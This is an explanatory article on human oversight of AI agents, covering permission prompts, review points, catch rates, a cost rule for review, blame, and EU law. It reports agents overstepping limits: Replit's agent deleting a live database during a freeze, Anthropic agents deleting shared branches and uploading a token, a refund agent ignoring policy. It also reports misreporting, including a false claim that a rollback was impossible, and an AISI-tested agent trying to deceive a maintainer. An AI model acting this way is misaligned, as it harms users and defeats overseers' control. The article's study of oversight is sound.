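# Human review of AI agents: when it is needed, when it holds up work, and how to organise it

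## What does a human in the loop of an AI agent do?

Human review of AI agents means having a person approve, correct or check what an agent does. An AI agent can act as well as answer questions, using tools over several steps to do things such as run code, send email, edit records or pay out money. Companies that deploy agents usually keep a person somewhere in the process as a safeguard, an arrangement commonly called a "human in the loop". People use the term loosely, both for a support worker who must click a button before each refund goes out and for a manager who reads through a few of last week's refunds but has no power over money that has already left.

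### A refund agent, step by step

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests, and a customer writes that a £60 kettle arrived broken. The agent consists of a language model, written instructions from the shop, and tools that connect the model to the shop's systems. The model reads the message and looks up the purchase in the order database. This lookup is a tool call, meaning one action through one tool. Four more calls, in order, fetch the refund policy, return £60 to the customer's card through the payment system, send a confirmation email, and update the customer's record.

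OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* divides tools into three types: data tools, which retrieve information; action tools, which change something outside the agent; and agents that serve as tools for other agents. The difference between the first two matters to a reviewer because a mistaken lookup does little harm until a later action relies on it.

Products of this kind are already on sale. AWS's *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) describes an agent that looks up orders, processes refunds and updates customer records without human intervention. AWS's *Amazon Connect enhances its agent assistance capabilities* (2025) describes a version that helps a human representative by pulling the order history, calculating the refund and starting the return. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reported further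 additions to the product line.

The shop can set up its agent to stop before the payment and ask a member of staff to allow it, a request called a permission prompt. The software can also keep a trace, a record of the agent's steps, tool calls and stated reasons, whether or not anyone answers prompts. For example, AWS's *Amazon Connect now provides improved analytics and monitoring for AI agents* (2025) describes traces that contain the requests, the responses and the tools the agent invoked.

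### Three origins of the phrase

Three lines of work have merged in the current, loose use of "human in the loop", according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). In aviation, the human is an operator who must prevent harm when automation goes wrong. The paper's sources for this line include Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article on the "ironies" of automation. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human authorises a consequential act. The sources for this line include Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. In machine learning, the human supplies information that a system learns from, for instance by labelling the examples the system is most uncertain about.

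A worker who answers the refund agent's permission prompts may do all three jobs at once. The worker is supposed to stop bad payments, authorises the others, and supplies clicks that the agent's developer may later use as training data. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers treat approvals as evidence of success, a tired reviewer's careless clicks can train the next version of the agent to produce whatever gets approved.

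### In the loop and on the loop

Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons by how much the human does. With a human in the loop, the weapon can strike only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and strikes by itself while an operator watches and can override it. Human Rights Watch considered the human effectively out of the loop if supervision was too limited to matter. It quoted Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer, who wrote that oversight would be ineffective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

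Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give a sharper test based on what happens if the person does nothing. A person is in the loop if the process produces no result without their contribution, and on the loop if it runs by default but they can stop or change it. If the refund agent holds the £60 until a worker approves it, the worker is in the loop. If it sends the money after ten minutes unless the worker objects, the worker is on the loop. The worker's screen might look the same in both cases, but when they go to lunch, refunds stop in the first case and go out unchecked in the second. By the same test, a worker whose sign-off is compulsory is in the loop however routine it has become, and a representative who sits beside an AI assistant is in the loop only if the return cannot start without them.

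*Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) describes Salesforce customer service software in which supervisors watch live transcripts of an AI agent's chats and transfer a conversation to a human colleague when they judge it necessary. The workflow doesn't prompt them to make the transfer, so the safeguard depends on their attention.

Companies choose their arrangement as a design decision. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the role left to the user, and developers can choose among them whatever the agent's capability. Almost all practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that human in the loop is today's default, and many expected to move to human on the loop as confidence grows. One interviewee who worked on defence surveillance was an exception, because national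 law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions.

### Four points at which a person can check

A person can check an agent's plan before work starts, each action before it happens, the finished output, or a sample of cases afterwards. These checks catch different mistakes.

Reading an agent's plan takes little time. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a kettle and a shop's manager asks the agent to clear 400 refund requests. The agent proposes to find every order for that model, refund each one in full and email the buyers. One reading covers all 400 cases and can expose a misunderstanding of the task, such as a plan that includes a similar kettle outside the recall. Errors that occur later, such as a lookup that returns the wrong order or a step that departs from the plan, won't show up in that reading. Yet according to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers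 who oversee coding agents treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), an analysis of how programmers set up agents to work in repeated cycles, concludes that the human checkpoint belongs at the irreversible step, since users trust plausible-looking plans too readily.

When each action needs approval, a person checks it before the agent carries it out. For example, a worker who sees a proposed payment of £600 for a £60 kettle can refuse it before any money moves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends approval for irreversible actions such as deleting files, sending emails and making purchases, but generally not for reading files or searching the web. But a prompt usually shows one action at a time, so five refunds of £60 on the same order can each look fine to a worker who does not see the other four. No prompt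 appears for a step the agent skipped, such as looking up the policy. A worker who answers prompts all day may also stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue.

A reviewer who sees the finished output can judge the result as a whole. For a coding agent, that output is a completed change to a program. For the refund agent, it is a closed case with an amount, an email and an updated record, and the reviewer sees all five refunds together. If the shop holds all payments until someone has looked at the day's batch, the reviewer can still stop a bad one, which is why Baum and Laux group such delayed review with live intervention. If the payments have already gone, the reviewer can only try to recover the money. Output review also misses problems in how the agent reached an acceptable result. A refund may be correct even though the agent opened other customers' records along the way.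 Mitchell and colleagues add that agents can misreport what a tool returned or conceal a failure in their final report.

The usual way to find errors that no single case reveals is to review a sample of cases afterwards. The Korean news site Digital Today relayed an account from Suja Viswesan, a vice president at IBM, of a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds by itself. The account is second-hand and gives little detail, but it illustrates this type of error. Any one of those refunds might seem reasonable, but a reviewer who compared fifty of them with the written policy would have a good chance of seeing the pattern. The reviewer should check the raw log of actions as well as the agent's own summary, because the two can differ.

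Sampling does not help the cases already closed, and it often misses rare errors. If 1% of refunds are wrong, a random sample of 50 will contain no wrong refunds about 60% of the time.

### Approving an action, validating a result

Approval is a decision about whether an action may go ahead, while validation is a check of whether an output or action is correct and fit for its purpose. A worker can approve the £60 refund in two seconds because the amount is under the shop's limit. To validate it, the worker has to open the order, look at the photograph of the broken kettle and read the policy, which might take several minutes. A log of approvals therefore shows that someone allowed the actions, but not whether anyone checked them.

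Two numbers show how well a reviewer validates. The catch rate is the share of real mistakes that the reviewer stops, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct actions or outputs that the reviewer rejects. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 refunds, of which 40 are wrong, and the reviewer rejects 30 of the wrong refunds and 48 of the good ones. The catch rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and the false alarm rate is 48 out of 960, or 5%.

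Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of this reviewer's performance, though most managers would use it. The reviewer made the right call in 942 of 1,000 cases. A colleague who approved everything without reading would have been right in 960 cases but would have had a catch rate of zero.

That colleague is an extreme case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. The bias is hard to see from outside because a reviewer who has it catches fewer errors but raises few false alarms and keeps the queue moving quickly. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which experts also relied too much on AI.

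### How people supervised agents in early 2026

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives the most detailed picture of actual practice. It draws on two sources, each used for a different question.

In a sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software, about 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible; Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer. Humans were involved in 67% of calls on complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest ones.

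Claude made these classifications from the context of each call. When the researchers checked them by hand, Claude's "no human involved" labels were nearly always right, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the 73% as an upper bound. The figure could also be too low, because Anthropic cannot see reviews that happen later in a customer's own systems. Being involved "in some way" can also mean much less than approving each action.

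The 0.8% figure requires even more careful interpretation, because software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and a coding agent may read and edit files many times before it does anything permanent. The refund agent above makes five calls per case, and two of them, the payment and the email, are hard to undo. A shop that runs such an agent can learn almost nothing about its own exposure from an average across all of Anthropic's traffic.

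The other source is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asks the user to approve each action unless they turn this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs redirection. In the terms above, users move from being in the loop to being on the loop.

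That reading is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input, as Anthropic acknowledges, and people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. More importantly, the interruption rate doesn't show what share of mistakes users catch, because nobody counted the mistakes they let pass. Interruptions also happen for different reasons. When Claude sorted the reasons for a sample of them, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much.

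All of this data comes from one company's traffic in late 2025 and early 2026. The Claude Code figures come overwhelmingly from programming, where people can run the result to see whether it works. Checking a refund, legal or medical decision can take far more effort, and Anthropic expects trust to develop more slowly in such fields.

*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* covers a later count, based on a public collection of work cycles that programmers designed for their coding agents. Of these designs, 36% included human approval, mostly where an action was destructive, affected a live system, involved money or reached people outside the organisation. A refund, for example, involves money and reaches a customer. The 36% is not comparable with the 73%, which is based on individual tool calls.

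## When is human review of an agent necessary?

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how the law places people inside automated decisions, lists nine reasons a lawmaker might want a person involved. A person can correct the system's errors or take over when it fails. Those affected by a decision may want reasons, respect, or somebody to hold to account. A person can also slow the system down, connect it with its users, keep a job that automation would otherwise remove, or just show that somebody has done something about the risk. Crootof, Kaminski and Price suspect that many humans in the loop currently serve that last purpose, and note that policymakers rarely say which purpose they have in mind.

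A company that deploys an agent should be able to say why it needs a human reviewer, because someone checking for wrong payments needs different information from someone answering complaints. Four reasons matter most for agents. A mistake may be impossible to undo. A person may know or want something that the agent cannot find out by itself. The action may need authority that only a person or an office holds. Or there may be no automated check good enough to rely on. In some cases, each of these needs can be met with less work than human review takes, so it is worth looking for alternatives before adding a reviewer.

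### Mistakes that cannot be undone

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, his community for software businesses. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and that the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. SaaStr's account mentions eleven warnings in capital letters.

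The requirement for Lemkin's approval existed only as text in the agent's instructions, and no software held a command back until Lemkin answered. Lemkin seemed to be in the loop but was at best on the loop under Baum and Laux's test, which depends on what happens if the person does nothing.

The deletion was also reversible. The agent had reported that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data by hand. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the company had backups and a one-click restore for the whole project, according to The Stack. An agent's own report is therefore weak evidence of whether an action can be undone. The data's owner can check by practising a restore before the agent starts work.

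An enforced permission prompt might have stopped the deletion, provided that Lemkin read it properly after more than 100 hours of work with the agent. Replit chose a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone's attention: it separated the development database from the one that holds live data. SaaStr believes this separation would have prevented the deletion entirely. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent edits the development database, while the published app has its own production database. However, when the user publishes, changes to the structure of the development database carry over to production, which can include deleted tables. A person who wants to protect live data can therefore check these changes before publishing, instead of checking every command.

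Similar measures make many other actions less final. An email system can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, and a payment system can cap what an agent spends in a day. But these measures can't undo the leak of a password to a stranger or recover money that a fraudster has already withdrawn. For those actions, only a check beforehand helps, by either a person or a program.

### What only the user knows

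Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents did something they shouldn't have, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives some examples. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third attempted changes to a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning that the agent pursued the user's goal but took steps the user had not intended.

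Human review is sometimes necessary because only the user knows what a request means. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent issued a command to delete them from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. A more capable agent would guess better, but it still couldn't tell from "my job" alone which job the user meant, and the closest match could belong to a colleague.

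An automated checker faces the same gap. When Anthropic tested its checker on 52 real overreaching actions, it let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, it treated a request to tidy up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of similarly ambiguous requests, found a significantly higher miss rate, in particular because the checker did not monitor edits to files.

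A reviewer can supply the missing fact, but the agent can usually get it with less effort by asking a direct question. If the agent asks "Should I also delete the copies on the shared server?", the user knows what it needs to find out, whereas a permission prompt shows a command and the user has to notice that it would do more than they want. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a design for agent software that allows for both, with checkpoints that can pause the work to obtain permission, clarification or other input.

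Users also seem to contribute more when the agent asks about the whole task. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of requests to permit a single action. Anthropic suspects that many people approve single actions by reflex. Most single actions are also routine, while a plan contains many choices about what the user wants, so the gap doesn't prove that users read plans carefully.

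People can write down their standing preferences for an agent in advance. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour from students, journalists and collaborators. She would gain little from the agent if she had to approve every reply, but if she only looked at overall patterns afterwards, she would miss breaches of confidence that matter to her. They propose that she set out rules, values and conditions for escalation before the agent starts, then inspect what it did and revise what she wrote. A human assistant would pick up much of this from training and conversation, but she has to spell it out for an agent.

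I think escalation is the weak point of this proposal. Nobody can write down a preference about a situation they haven't imagined, so the agent has to recognise when a new case falls outside the rules. That judgement is close to the one about consent that Anthropic's checker got wrong.

### Decisions that belong to a person or an office

An agent may know the right decision and still lack the authority to make it, just as a shop assistant may know that a $5,000 refund is justified but need the manager's signature. Often the manager can give that authority in advance, for example by allowing the agent to pay any refund under $100 that meets the policy without separate approval. Review of each case is necessary only where the person in charge cannot, or should not, delegate the decision in this way.

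A finding of fraud is a good candidate for human review. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect fraud in benefit claims. As Crootof and colleagues recount, it flagged people and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor. If they did not answer, it charged them with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these findings were wrong. When a human reviewer took part, 44% were wrong. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every fraud determination.

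The comparison suggests that review helped, although the reviewed cases may have differed from the rest. But an office that wrongly accuses people 44% of the time has not done its duty just because an official took part. Other measures would have addressed much of the harm, such as a notice that reaches the accused person and a rule against taking money before hearing their side.

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that public offices keep their democratic legitimacy only if a human is responsible for every outcome, and that an AI system cannot take that responsibility. On this view, even a perfectly accurate MIDAS would need an official who answers for its findings. The argument doesn't require the official to approve each finding. An official who sets the criteria, hears appeals and can reverse decisions may have a better claim to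 be responsible than a clerk who clicks through a queue. In some fields, the law requires a person to be involved.

### When no automated check is reliable

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list and test every possible sequence of an agent's actions beforehand, because developers build agents to handle tasks without step-by-step instructions. Testing agents over many steps also costs far more than testing single answers, so most companies that deploy agents can't afford to test them thoroughly. Somebody therefore has to judge some actions while the agent is running.

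The need for human review varies by task. Automated tests can check whether a program sorts a list correctly, but a person has to judge whether a letter to a bereaved customer is tactful. The need also changes as automated checkers improve. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that a checker would replace permission prompts by default for most of its individual and team plans, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

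However, a person isn't necessarily a reliable check just because no automated check exists. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested agents on a security task with open internet access and some of the developers' safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned actions outside the test in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a harmful change to a public software project and tried to deceive a maintainer (one of the people who run the project) into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

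The incident is probably the best recent evidence that human review can stop something serious. The maintainer could refuse, and was judging a complete proposal rather than one command in a long series. But AISI found that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. The agent had also been trying to influence the maintainer's judgement, which someone reviewing ordinary mistakes does not have to deal with. AISI's main remedies were monitoring that can block actions as they happen and tighter controls on internet access.

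### A rule for deciding when review pays

Once less demanding substitutes for review are in place, an operator can estimate whether review is worth the effort. If p is the chance that an action is a harmful mistake, and L is the irreversible loss from such a mistake, then the expected loss per action without review is p × L.

A reviewer with a catch rate of d stops that share of the mistakes, which leaves an expected loss of p × (1 − d) × L. The review itself costs c, mostly in working time. The reviewer also raises some false alarms. A share 1 − p of the actions are fine, the reviewer rejects a share f of those, and each wrong rejection costs w, perhaps because a customer has to write in again. Review pays if the total cost with it is lower than the total without it:

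p × (1 − d) × L + c + (1 − p) × f × w < p × L

Subtracting p × (1 − d) × L from both sides and swapping them gives the rule:

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × w

The left side is the loss the reviewer prevents, and the right side is what the reviewer costs. The table applies the rule to two cases, ignoring false alarms and assuming that a review costs $1.50, or three minutes of a worker's time at $30 an hour. The lower catch rate, 13.6%, is the share of dangerous commands that paid testers stopped in an Anthropic experiment, and the higher one is an assumption.

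| | Refund | Database deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful mistake (p) | 1% | 0.1% |
| Loss that cannot be undone (L) | $200 | $500,000 |
| Expected loss without review | $2.00 | $500 |
| Loss prevented at an 80% catch rate | $1.60 | $400 |
| Loss prevented at a 13.6% catch rate | $0.27 | $68 |
| Cost of a review (c) | $1.50 | $1.50 |

Reviewing refunds barely pays with a good reviewer, who prevents $1.60 of losses for $1.50, and it loses money with a poor one. The break-even catch rate is 75%. A few false alarms can erase the good reviewer's gain. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of the valid refunds and each rejection costs the shop $3, false alarms add about 15 cents per case, and the 10-cent gain becomes a 5-cent loss. For the database deletion, the break-even catch rate is only 0.3%, so almost any reviewer is worth $1.50.

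The catch rate and the cost are linked, though. People who click through prompts don't spend three minutes on each, and two seconds of the same worker's time costs less than 2 cents. If a two-second glance at each refund prevented 27 cents of losses, it would save more than it cost. But the interruption may take up much more than two seconds of a busy person's time.

Review can be worth its cost and still be a poor safeguard. At the lower catch rate, the reviewer of database deletions prevents $68 of an expected loss of $500 and leaves the other $432. The rule compares review with doing nothing, so an operator should apply it again after considering other measures. If a tested backup reduces the loss from a deletion to $2,000 of lost working time, the expected loss per action falls from $500 to $2, the same as for a refund. Review at the lower catch rate is then no longer worth its $1.50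 cost.

### Where the rule breaks down

Nobody knows p exactly, and how much this matters depends on L. For the database deletion, review at the lower catch rate is worth its cost if p is above about 1 in 45,000. An operator would need around 136,000 test runs without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that p is below that. Few operators will ever have that evidence, so they should review such actions without waiting for a better estimate. The refund case is harder to settle. A reviewer who catches 80% of mistakes breaks even at a p of 0.94%, and even after checking 10,000 refunds, the shop would know p only to within about 0.2 percentage points.

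Past error rates are also a poor guide to deliberate attacks. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, an honest mistake, instructions an attacker has planted in something the agent reads, and a model that pursues its own goals. A log of past refunds gives a fair idea of how often the first two happen. But an attacker who finds a message that makes the agent pay out will send it again, and p for those requests may rise from almost zero to almost one overnight.

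The rule also leads to too little review when an operator counts only its own losses and its agent's mistakes harm other people. In Michigan, the agency saved staff time while the people it wrongly accused lost wages. In the AISI case, the software maintainer had no part in the test and had never agreed to serve as its safeguard. L therefore has to include losses to outsiders, and somebody other than the operator may have to make the operator count them.

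Linked mistakes can cause a much larger loss than independent ones, even when the expected loss is the same. If an agent issues 400 refunds of $200 and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about four will be wrong, for a loss of $800. If instead there is a 1% chance that the agent misreads the policy and gets all 400 wrong, the expected loss is still $800, but the actual loss could be $80,000. A small shop could absorb $800 but might not survive losing $80,000. The best form of review also differs, because a reviewer who spots a misread policy in the first few refunds can stop the rest, while catching all four independent errors requires checking every refund.

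Reviewers' errors may be linked too. If five reviewers each have an independent 80% chance of spotting the misread policy, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 times. If they all share the agent's misunderstanding of the policy, five reviewers are no better than one. Baum and colleagues describe a related difficulty with agents that take many small steps, where each step has low stakes but the combined effect can be severe. The rule might never recommend a review if it is applied to each step separately.

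Some reasons for review are not about cost. One argument that Crootof and colleagues discuss is that an automated decision on an important matter treats a person as an object, even if the decision is correct. In its strong form, the mere presence of a human decision-maker is a mark of respect, so a human who approves everything without reading would be enough. In a weaker form, which they find easier to accept, the human matters for what they do, such as considering individual circumstances or letting the person respond. This avoids the problem with the strong form, but it also means that another arrangement, such as a real right of appeal, might serve just as well. Either way, a person accused of fraud has no less of a claim to be heard when a hearing costs more than the expected loss.

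### Responsibility without control

Organisations sometimes keep a human in the loop so that there is somebody to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish stresses that this can happen by accident as well as by design.

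One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water because they wrongly thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the reading they relied on was misleading. Managers had also ignored filters that kept clogging. Newspapers nevertheless reported the accident as human error, meaning the operators' error rather than the designers' or managers'.

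Crootof and colleagues give the more recent example of a collision involving the US Navy destroyer *McCain*. The ship's touchscreens showed which station controlled the steering, but the notice was so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same navigation system on its destroyers.

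The closest case to agent review is the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber employed a safety driver to watch the system and take over in an emergency. A preliminary investigation found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. The safety driver was looking down and may have been watching a video. Police suggested early on that Uber was not at fault, and the driver faced possible criminal charges.

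This case is harder to judge than Three Mile Island, because the driver may really have been negligent. But Uber had given a person a task that decades of research show people do badly, and had removed the device that would have compensated for a lapse. It seems right to hold the driver responsible for watching a video, and Uber for creating a situation in which that lapse could kill someone.

Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and its manufacturer was blamed. Elish points out that the facts took months of inquiry to emerge, and that the technicians had no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned. This suggests a precaution for agent reviewers, which is to record in the trace exactly what a permission prompt displayed and how long the reviewer had to answer. An investigator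 can then tell a careless reviewer from one who could not have known about the problem.

People's sense of responsibility also depends on whether they have a real choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. A simulated AI system offered each participant one, two, four or all six of the possible actions, and participants could also reject them all. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants offered only one action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, but they did not hold the developer more responsible. Those offered two actions felt about as responsible as those offered six.

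Participants with one option also made the best decisions, because the AI system had removed all the wrong ones. The design that worked best for the drone therefore also weakened the overseer's sense of responsibility. Participants could reject everything, but this rarely helped, and they did it in fewer than 2% of decisions. A worker whose only realistic option is to click "approve" is in much the same position. The experiment measured volunteers' feelings with no real drone at risk, and a person can feel responsible without being responsible. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by adding a pointless second option to make overseers feel more responsible.

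Crootof and colleagues argue that a person can legitimately be responsible for a decision if they have the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make it. For the worker who reviews refunds, power means being able to refuse a payment or stop the agent without being penalised for slowing the queue. Information means seeing the order, the photograph and the policy as well as the agent's summary. Judgement requires enough training to recognise a bad refund. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* adds that accountable people need discretion as well as something to lose, and that people in a moral crumple zone lack this discretion.

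Time is the easiest of these to check. If a proper review takes three minutes, one person can do 160 in an eight-hour day. A manager who sends that person 1,000 refunds a day allows about 29 seconds for each, and is responsible for most of the mistakes that get through. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly argues that failures are often outside the human's control, and that legal responsibility should depend on what the set-up allows the person to do.

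One objection is that excusing reviewers who lack control could leave nobody answerable when an agent causes harm. Baum and colleagues reply that the person who deploys an agent and sets its rules had an earlier chance to take precautions. That person therefore owes those harmed an explanation, which is a weaker demand than blame and applies even if they did nothing wrong. This could still be unfair to someone who wrote sensible rules and could not foresee how the agent would apply them, so Baum and colleagues also ask where the failure occurred. The rules may have been poor, the system may have translated them badly, the agent may have departed from them, or nobody may have inspected the results.

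In the Replit case, Lemkin had stated the rule eleven times and the agent still broke it. One could fairly ask Lemkin why there was no tested backup, but enforcing the freeze was up to Replit because, according to SaaStr, users could not do it themselves.

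## What do laws and regulators require?

Two European Union laws deal most directly with human review of automated systems. The AI Act, passed in 2024, requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts important decisions about people made without human involvement. Neither would normally stop an online shop from letting an agent pay small refunds without review. Refunds are not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and a small refund rarely affects anyone enough for the GDPR rule to apply. Both laws can apply, however, to an employer whose agent screens job applicants.

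### What an overseer must be able to do

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, or if Annex III lists its use. The listed uses include hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and some police and border work.

Article 14 tells the providers of these systems (mostly the companies that develop them) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, part of an online guide to the Act, sets out five things that the overseer must be able to do:

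- understand what the system can and cannot do, well enough to monitor it and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

This list does not require a person to approve each output. The measures have to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a person on the loop could be enough for some systems. The last two abilities are harder to provide for an agent than for a program that only gives advice. If an overseer stops an agent halfway through sending 800 rejection emails, only some of the applicants will have been told they were rejected. To stop in a safe state, the software may therefore have to hold all the emails until someone releases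 the batch.

The clause on automation bias is weak because providers only have to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency, and a person can be aware of it and still accept a wrong answer. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing can't easily deal with such requirements. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but testing whether overseers rely too much on a system means observing them at work, preferably on cases where the right answer is known.

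Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. According to the Act's recital 73, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two people can come from different organisations, and one can be the person operating the system.

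A second reviewer adds little if the same lookalikes fool both. The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it doesn't apply if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

### The employer's part

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If the system helps to make decisions about people, deployers must tell those people that it is being used.

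This is close to Crootof and colleagues' conditions for responsibility, but it leaves out time, unless "support" includes it. Article 26 sets no maximum caseload and lets deployers organise their own staff.

The article also does not define competence. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. A chart shows who has the job, but not whether that person can recognise a bad decision or has the authority to reverse it.

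### The move to December 2027

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, postponed this to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Systems that providers put on the market before the new date may stay exempt for much longer, because the Act's requirements apply to them only once their design changes significantly. Later copies of the same system are also exempt, so an employer could buy a screening product in 2028 and still fall outside Articles 14 and 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Suppliers of agents often replace the underlying language model, and it is unsettled whether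 that counts as a significant design change.

The same regulation softened a separate duty to train staff. Employers must now support their staff's "AI literacy" but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The regulation did not change the wording of Article 26's requirement for competent overseers, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

### When a human step is too thin

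Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

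Data protection authorities still treat a decision as "solely" automated if an employee routinely applies the machine's result without influencing it, so a company cannot escape the rule by having someone click "confirm". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. This is stricter than Baum and Laux's test for being in the loop, which a routine sign-off can pass.

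*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) usually called the SCHUFA ruling, addressed a related problem. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, referred to as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked, SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its business partners made the actual decisions.

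The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, people in OQ's position would have nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the lender's decision and the lender generally could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it.

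The ruling depends heavily on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, stresses that the score counted as a decision because of this finding. The outcome might be different for a bank that weighed the score against other evidence. In its ruling, the court gave no percentage for "strongly" and did not examine how carefully bank staff looked at applications.

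It is hard to tell how carefully people review an agent's work from how often they agree with it. A recruiter who accepts 98% of an agent's recommendations may be approving them without checking, or may be checking the work of a very good agent.

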